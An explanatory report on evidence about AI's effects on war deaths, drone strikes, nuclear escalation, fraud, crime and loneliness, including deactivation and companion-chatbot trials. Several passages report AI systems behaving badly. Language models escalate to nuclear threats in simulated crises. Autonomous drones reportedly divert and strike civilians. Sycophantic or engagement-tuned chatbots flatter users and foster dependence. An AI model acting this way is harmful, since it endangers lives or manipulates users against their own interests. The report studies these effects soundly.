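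A leaked Israeli database from May 2025 listed 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead, when Gaza's health authorities had recorded about 53,000 deaths. Named fighters were therefore about 17% of the dead, and counting fighters the army could not name would raise that share. The figure is hard to reconcile with claims that the strikes were very precise, but it covers strikes planned both with and without AI. Commanders reportedly allowed 15 to 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, which was a human decision. Nobody has published a comparison of similar strikes with and without AI, so AI's effect on deaths in Gaza is unknown.

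### Drones in Ukraine and elsewhere

Recorded drone strikes rose from 364 worldwide in 2018 to more than 42,000 in 2025, and 57% of the 2025 strikes were in Ukraine. Over the whole period, Ukraine had almost half of the strikes but 16.5% of the deaths, while Palestine had 2.6% of the strikes and 22% of the deaths. A recorded strike in Palestine therefore killed about 25 times as many people on average as one in Ukraine, which suggests that how many people drones kill depends far more on where and how an army uses them than on the technology.

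Most of these drones have a human pilot. In Ukraine, AI is mainly used in the last part of the flight, when image recognition can keep a drone on target after jamming cuts the radio link. Russia's V2U also selects its own targets. In May 2025, seven of them reportedly diverted from a planned mission and attacked a column of vehicles and civilians. Ukrainian intelligence estimated that Russia launched 30 to 50 V2Us a day, while Ukraine's procurement agency alone supplied 2.4 million piloted drones in a year, or about 6,600 a day.

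Ukraine's armed forces attributed 96% of Russian casualties in March 2026 to drones. Even if the figure is accurate, it does not show how many soldiers would have survived without drones, since artillery would have killed some of them. It also does not separate drones that use AI from those that do not.

Drones also let groups that could never afford an air force attack from the air. The Institute for Economics & Peace counts 565 armed groups that carried out at least one drone attack between 2018 and 2025. AI could make this worse by letting one person control a swarm, which can overwhelm defences whose missiles cost more than the drones they shoot down. So far, though, cheap drones have not produced a worldwide surge in terrorism, and deaths from terrorism fell by 28% in the latest year, to their lowest level since 2008. Here too, no study has estimated the number of deaths with and without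 AI.

### Arms races and nuclear decisions

World military spending reached $2.9 trillion in 2025. AI directly accounts for little of the increase, since most of it came from European countries responding to Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The Pentagon's contract for Maven, its main AI targeting system, is capped at about $1.3 billion over several years. The greater danger is that governments afraid of falling behind will hand decisions to AI systems before those systems are reliable, and that leaders will have less time to think in a crisis.

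The best evidence on how AI affects the risk of nuclear war comes from simulations. In a 2026 study, three leading AI models played 21 nuclear crises against each other. Tactical nuclear weapons were part of 95% of the games, and at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack in 76%. In an earlier study, all five language models tested escalated conflicts. These results are good reasons to keep such models away from nuclear weapons, but the simulated crises had no real consequences, and no government is known to let a model make launch decisions. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control of those decisions. The simulations do not measure how much AI has changed the risk of a real war.

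### Forecasting, mediation and repression

AI might also prevent violence. Researchers in Uppsala and Oslo run ViEWS, a system that forecasts conflict deaths month by month, which could help aid agencies prepare. A forecast saves lives only if someone acts on it, and if they prevent the predicted deaths, the forecast looks wrong. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor measure of its value. Nobody has shown that places with AI forecasts have fewer deaths than similar places without them.

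The evidence on mediation is better, but it comes from political disagreements, not wars. In a 2024 study of more than 5,700 people in Britain, an AI system drafted statements that groups divided over issues such as Brexit could accept. Participants rated them clearer and less biased than statements by human mediators, and the groups ended up less divided. In Ukraine, the demining charity HALO Trust has used AI to turn drone images into minefield maps in hours instead of days. That should let people return sooner, but the time saved doesn't measure injuries avoided.

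Governments can also use AI to keep order by force. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman found that Chinese local governments bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest, and that protests then became less likely in conditions that would normally encourage them. The study is one of the few to compare places with more and less AI, but it measures protests, not deaths. Fewer violent protests would improve a country's Global Peace Index score. The index also penalises political imprisonment, but not the fear that deters people from protesting.

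### Fraud and murder

Fraud is the crime that AI has most obviously made easier. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call with colleagues who were all AI-generated fakes. National totals are much less certain. Americans reported $16.6 billion in losses from internet crime to the FBI in 2024, a third more than in 2023. That figure depends on victims coming forward. It also covers every kind of online crime, with or without AI, and victims often cannot tell whether software wrote a message or cloned a voice.

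The consultancy Deloitte has projected that generative AI could raise American fraud losses from $12.3 billion in 2023 to $40 billion by 2027. The 2023 figure is close to the FBI's total for all internet crime that year ($12.5 billion), so it should not be read as a count of AI fraud. The right measure would be the losses AI adds beyond what the same criminals would have stolen with ordinary emails and phone calls, but no official statistics provide it.

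Homicides are easier to count than war deaths because there is usually a body. They are also numerous and mostly separate events, which makes their trend much more reliable. The trend is hard to credit to AI, because most of the fall since 2008 came before chatbots existed, and homicide rates have moved in opposite directions in countries with access to the same AI. Chile's rate has tripled since 2017, while the Dominican Republic's more than halved in a decade. El Salvador's government reports a rate of 1.9 per 100,000 after detaining more than 84,000 suspected gang members. Gangs, policing and politics explain these differences far better than AI does.

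Police trials could isolate AI's effect on crime, but few have been run. In Los Angeles, researchers randomly chose the days on which officers patrolled areas picked by an algorithm instead of by human analysts, and estimated that patrolling the algorithm's areas reduced crime by 7.4%. Some of the researchers had founded a company that sold the software. A trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no significant reduction. Both trials mainly concerned property crime, so they are little help in explaining murder rates.

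### Weighing a small risk of a very large war

A rare catastrophe can outweigh benefits that people enjoy every day. American users' own valuations of AI added up to about $172 billion a year. At the US government's value of a statistical life, $13.7 million, that is worth as much as preventing about 12,600 deaths a year. If AI also raises the yearly chance of a huge war, the benefit disappears when:

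added risk per year × Americans killed = 12,600

| Americans the war would kill | Added yearly risk that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 in 80 |
| 10 million | 1 in 800 |
| 100 million | 1 in 8,000 |

This rough calculation leaves out deaths in other countries, the people who would never be born and AI's other benefits, and it counts a death in a catastrophe the same as a death in a car crash. Someone who cares especially about the survival of civilisation would accept only a much smaller risk than the table shows.

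We cannot tell from history whether AI has added a risk of this size. The 81 years since the last nuclear attack are consistent, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a yearly risk of nuclear war as high as 3.6%, almost 30 times the 1-in-800 figure. AI could also have lowered the risk, for example by helping analysts recognise a false alarm.

One objection to this reasoning is that anyone can make a catastrophe dominate the sum by inventing a probability. But leaving the risk out assumes it is zero, which is also a guess. It is more honest to show the measured benefits alongside a range of possible risks, so readers can see which risks would change the conclusion.

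Governments can also limit the risk while keeping the benefits. For example, a country can keep AI out of its nuclear command and still let its citizens use chatbots. The risk and the benefits are harder to separate where the same advances make chatbots more useful and weapons more capable.

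## Experiments that give people AI or take it away

Figures on wages, illness and violence don't measure how life feels to people who use AI. Researchers have studied this by giving people chatbots for between 15 minutes and several weeks, and more recently by paying regular users to stop. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of everyday use so far, paying Americans to go without AI for two weeks (*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*).

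### Two weeks without AI

The researchers screened 7,900 ChatGPT users on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. To qualify, people had to use ChatGPT as their main AI assistant, for at least 15 minutes a day, and have used it for at least a month. They also had to browse mainly with Chrome and be willing to give up AI for $40 a week. Of the 1,250 people who qualified, 625 took part between May and July 2026. Most participants (84%) used ChatGPT most often for productivity. Only about 3% of the topics in participants' conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection.

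Zhao and colleagues randomly assigned 306 participants to avoid AI for 14 days and 319 to avoid it for one day. Everyone could earn $22.25 for answering surveys, plus $80 for staying off AI in the two-week group or $5.71 in the one-day group. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked each person's list of ChatGPT conversations, which also showed messages sent from a phone. Among those who finished the last survey, 81% of the two-week group and 92% of the one-day group appeared to have fully complied. The researchers could have missed someone who used a different chatbot on a phone and didn't admit it.

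The table gives the effect of the longer break in standard deviations. The ranges are approximate, worked out from the published p-values.

| Outcome | Effect | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | −0.19 to −0.01 |
| Social support | +0.10 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Frequency of in-person contact | +0.18 | 0.03 to 0.34 |
| Satisfaction with social contact | +0.14 | 0.00 to 0.28 |
| Number of people met each day | +0.15 | 0.04 to 0.26 |
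| Time spent socialising | +0.13 | −0.01 to 0.27 |
| Time spent working | −0.05 | −0.20 to 0.11 |
| Loneliness two weeks afterwards | −0.16 | −0.30 to −0.03 |
| Emotional state two weeks afterwards | +0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| Wider well-being two weeks afterwards | +0.07 | −0.06 to 0.19 |

A fall of 0.10 standard deviations would make someone in the middle of the group less lonely than about 54% of it. The true effect could be twice as large or close to zero. The average difference in time spent socialising was not statistically significant, but it grew over the two weeks.

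Going without AI did not significantly change people's mood or wider psychological well-being, either during the break or two weeks later. It also did not change how long they worked, although they may have got less done in the same hours.

About 8% of the two-week group wrote that they had asked other people for help they would normally have got from AI, such as asking relatives for recipes. The break reduced loneliness more among people who had had a ChatGPT account for longer, but the time people usually spent on AI each day made no difference to the effect. If AI caused loneliness mainly by taking up people's time, the heaviest users should have benefited most from the break. The results fit better with people slowly losing the habit of asking each other for things.

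### How much weight the result can bear

Participants knew whether they had given up AI for a day or for two weeks, so some may have reported the improvement they thought the researchers wanted. Having the comparison group abstain for a day reduces this problem, because both groups took part in an experiment about quitting. Participants also did not report a better mood, as they probably would have if they were only trying to please the researchers.

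The participants' self-reports may be unreliable. Two weeks after the experiment, the two-week group reported spending less time on AI than the one-day group, by 0.43 standard deviations, but the ChatGPT records that 326 participants shared showed no significant difference. The records are too imprecise to prove that people exaggerated, but anyone who underreported their AI use could also have underreported their loneliness.

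More people dropped out of the one-day group (26%) than the two-week group (14%), perhaps because the one-day group had less money at stake. The extra dropouts could explain the whole effect only if they had become about 0.7 standard deviations less lonely compared with the people who stayed. That is unlikely, but a smaller difference could explain part of the effect.

The researchers had also planned their sample size to detect an effect of 0.3, three times what they found. When a study is too small to reliably detect an effect, statistically significant results tend to overestimate it. The researchers had originally planned to compare only the first and last surveys, but the published analysis uses all five. Zhao and colleagues report that the planned method gives effects of similar size and direction. A grant from OpenAI helped pay the participants, but the company had no part in the design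 or analysis.

### Fifteen minutes with a companion

Giving lonely people a chatbot can make them feel less lonely, at least for a while. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) tested chatbots they had instructed to behave like a friend. In one experiment, they randomly assigned people to spend 15 minutes in different ways and asked them to rate their loneliness from 0 to 100 before and after.

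| Activity | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|
| Talking to a chatbot | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Talking to another person | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Watching YouTube | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 41.2 | 46.1 |

The chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as a stranger did. Its benefit looks larger compared with doing nothing, which made people lonelier, than compared with watching YouTube, after which loneliness fell slightly, though that fall may have been chance. Only 37 to 58 people were included for each activity, because the researchers excluded about half of those they had recruited, mostly for failing a confusing comprehension question. Including the people who failed that question did not change the conclusions.

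In a second experiment, which lasted a week, people who talked to the companion for 15 minutes a day were on average 5.9 points less lonely after a conversation than before it. But loneliness fell at least as fast over the week in a comparison group who only answered a daily survey. Talking to the companion therefore seems to have relieved loneliness each day without the effect building up.

De Freitas and colleagues also compared different kinds of chatbot. Fifteen minutes with the companion chatbot lowered loneliness by 8.7 points, compared with 2.1 points for an assistant that avoided emotional replies. A bot that could only do sums, unit conversions and grammar made no difference to loneliness. Most participants in the deactivation experiment used ChatGPT for tasks, so they had less of this relief to lose when they stopped.

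### Several weeks of conversation

Longer trials have mostly found no lasting benefit from companion chatbots. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial with 296 students in their first semester. For two weeks, each student either texted a randomly chosen fellow student, talked to a supportive chatbot called Sam or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted a person became less lonely. Talking to Sam did no more for loneliness than writing in the journal, though students felt less negative after talking to Sam than after writing. Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners, but students were more likely to offer support in return to a person.

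Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either talking to the companion app Replika or playing word games. They found no significant overall effect on people's social health or relationships. With so few participants, they could easily have missed an effect as small as 0.10 standard deviations.

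*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial, which gave 981 people a chatbot for four weeks. The researchers varied whether people typed or spoke to it and whether the conversations were personal. Neither variation significantly affected loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on AI or problematic use. But people who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on these outcomes, which may be because it harmed them or because lonelier people used it more. Everyone had a chatbot, as Ruan and colleagues point out, so the trial cannot show whether a month with one is better than a month without.

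The same uncertainty affects studies that follow existing users. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who were more involved with their chatbots spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. Zhang and colleagues estimate the link between involvement and well-being through this route by multiplying the two relationships:

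−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

If the links are causal, someone one standard deviation more involved than average would have well-being only 0.02 standard deviations lower because they spent less time with others. But the researchers measured time with others and well-being in the same survey, so unhappiness could have come first and kept people at home. Nearly two-thirds of the original participants were missing from the second survey. 404 Media reports a similar link between chatbot use and loneliness among more than 2,000 people followed for a year, but loneliness could have come first there too.

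These findings conflict less than they appear to, because a conversation with AI can relieve loneliness for an evening even if a habit of turning to AI can leave people with fewer reasons to contact others. A 15-minute experiment can measure only the short-term relief. Trials that give people a chatbot for ten minutes a day barely change their routines, and the participants have no long-standing habits to break. To detect the effect of such habits, researchers have to take AI away from people who already rely on it.

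### Chatbots as treatment

The strongest positive results come from chatbots built to treat people who are unwell. In 2025 Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues at Dartmouth College published a trial of Therabot, a generative AI chatbot trained to provide therapy. The trial involved 210 adults who had symptoms of depression or anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. Among those with depression, scores on a symptom scale from 0 to 27 fell over four weeks by 6.1 points for people using Therabot and by 2.6 points for people on a waiting list.

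That is a much larger effect than any in the studies of general users, partly because people with depression have more room to improve. But a waiting list is a weak comparison, because people on it receive no attention and know that help will come later. The trial therefore cannot show how Therabot compares with a human therapist or even a good self-help book. Researchers also monitored the conversations for safety, which a free chatbot does not offer.

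A well-being tool can also help people who are not patients. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a randomised trial among university students in which loneliness fell over the semester in both groups, but faster among those with the AI tool. Without a comparison group, the researchers would have credited the tool with the effect of settling in and making friends. The tool mainly increased positive feelings rather than reducing anxiety, anger or depression.

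### Demanding money to leave, then feeling better

Deactivation experiments began with social media. Before the 2018 American midterm elections, the economists Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri, Sarah Eichmeyer and Matthew Gentzkow paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. Half of the users they surveyed wanted at least $100 to do so. Yet those who deactivated reported well-being 0.09 standard deviations higher than a comparison group who kept their accounts active. They spent more time with friends and family but knew less about the news. After the experiment, they used Facebook about a fifth less than the comparison group.

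Allcott, Gentzkow and others later repeated the experiment with about 35,000 Facebook and Instagram users before the 2020 election. Quitting Facebook for six weeks improved people's emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations, and quitting Instagram for the same period improved it by 0.04. According to PetaPixel's *Stanford Paid 35,000 People to Find Out if Quitting Instagram Makes You* (2025), the effects might be weaker in a less tense political period. The Star's *Study finds mental health benefit to one-week social media break* (2025) cites two reviews of smaller experiments, one that found no effects and one, covering 32 experiments, that found small gains.

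A sample of 625 is far too small to detect an effect of 0.06 reliably. The range for emotional state after the AI break includes zero and an improvement of 0.12, so quitting AI may have no effect on people's mood or may improve it as much as quitting Facebook does.

People may demand $100 to give up Facebook, even though it makes them feel slightly worse, because they want more from it than a good mood, such as news or a way to organise events. Their choice would then be reasonable, and Facebook would improve their lives on the preference account of well-being but not on the experience account. Alternatively, they may misjudge how they will feel or use Facebook out of habit. Fear of missing out is a weaker explanation, because people who left while others stayed should then have felt worse. They could still have demanded money if they had expected to miss out more than they did.

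After four weeks off Facebook, users asked for up to 14% less money to stay off it for another four. If they had originally asked for so much mostly because they misjudged life without Facebook, the amount should have fallen further. Habit could still explain much of it, since four weeks may not be long enough to break a habit.

Experiments with AI have found stronger signs that people can want a product without benefiting from it. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal calculations to make some versions warm and eager for friendship and others cold and formal. People at first rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth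 conversation the gap had shrunk to four. Meanwhile, users of the warm versions became sadder at the end of conversations, and keener than users of the cold versions to seek AI companionship in future.

The warm versions of the AI slightly improved people's mood right after each conversation but did not improve their emotional health over the month (estimated difference 0.00 standard deviations, range −0.05 to 0.05). Kirk and colleagues calculate that for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one additional person came to want the AI more while liking it less.

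People also choose chatbots that may make their other relationships less satisfying. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, compared a sycophantic chatbot, which affirmed whatever users thought, with a neutral one. After three weeks of discussing personal problems, users of the sycophantic version were less satisfied with their contact with other people (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). In a separate experiment, 55% of 500 people preferred the sycophantic version to neutral and challenging ones. Those who preferred it tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than others to say its advice was the most useful.

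Such results weaken the case for using willingness to pay to measure benefit when people use AI for company, but less so when they use it to write a spreadsheet formula. The deactivation experiment also doesn't show that the $172 billion estimate of AI's value to Americans is wrong, because it admitted only people who would give up AI for $40 a week, or about $173 a month. On the curve that Brynjolfsson and colleagues fitted to their survey, about a quarter of users would refuse that amount, and they account for nearly nine-tenths of the estimate. For example, someone with a disability who needs AI to do their job might demand far more than $40 a week and feel much worse without it.

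### What random assignment leaves open

Random assignment accounts for question order, the news and differences between generous and harsh raters, but using AI could still change a person's standards. In the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, users of the sycophantic chatbot spent as much time with other people as users of the neutral one. Their conversations with friends may have been just as good as before, and only their standard for feeling understood may have risen. The loss is real if they now enjoy those conversations less, but not if they enjoy them as much and just rate them lower. Loneliness scores have a similar weakness, because loneliness depends on the gap between the company people have and the company they want. After two weeks without AI, people reported seeing more of others, which suggests that they did have more company, although this was also self-reported.

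An individual's break from AI also cannot show what would happen if everyone stopped. The participants' friends and colleagues still had chatbots, so they could look up the answer when someone asked them for help. If nobody had AI, people might turn to each other more often and loneliness could fall further, or they might be too busy doing their own work by hand to talk. Giving up chatbots for two weeks also doesn't remove any benefits AI has brought to a person's medical care, their employer's profits and road safety, or any harm it has done to their job prospects.

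Researchers could learn more by randomly choosing whole workplaces or student halls to go without chatbots. They could then see how people behave when those around them have also stopped using them, and whether a person asked for a recipe enjoys the conversation as much as the person asking.
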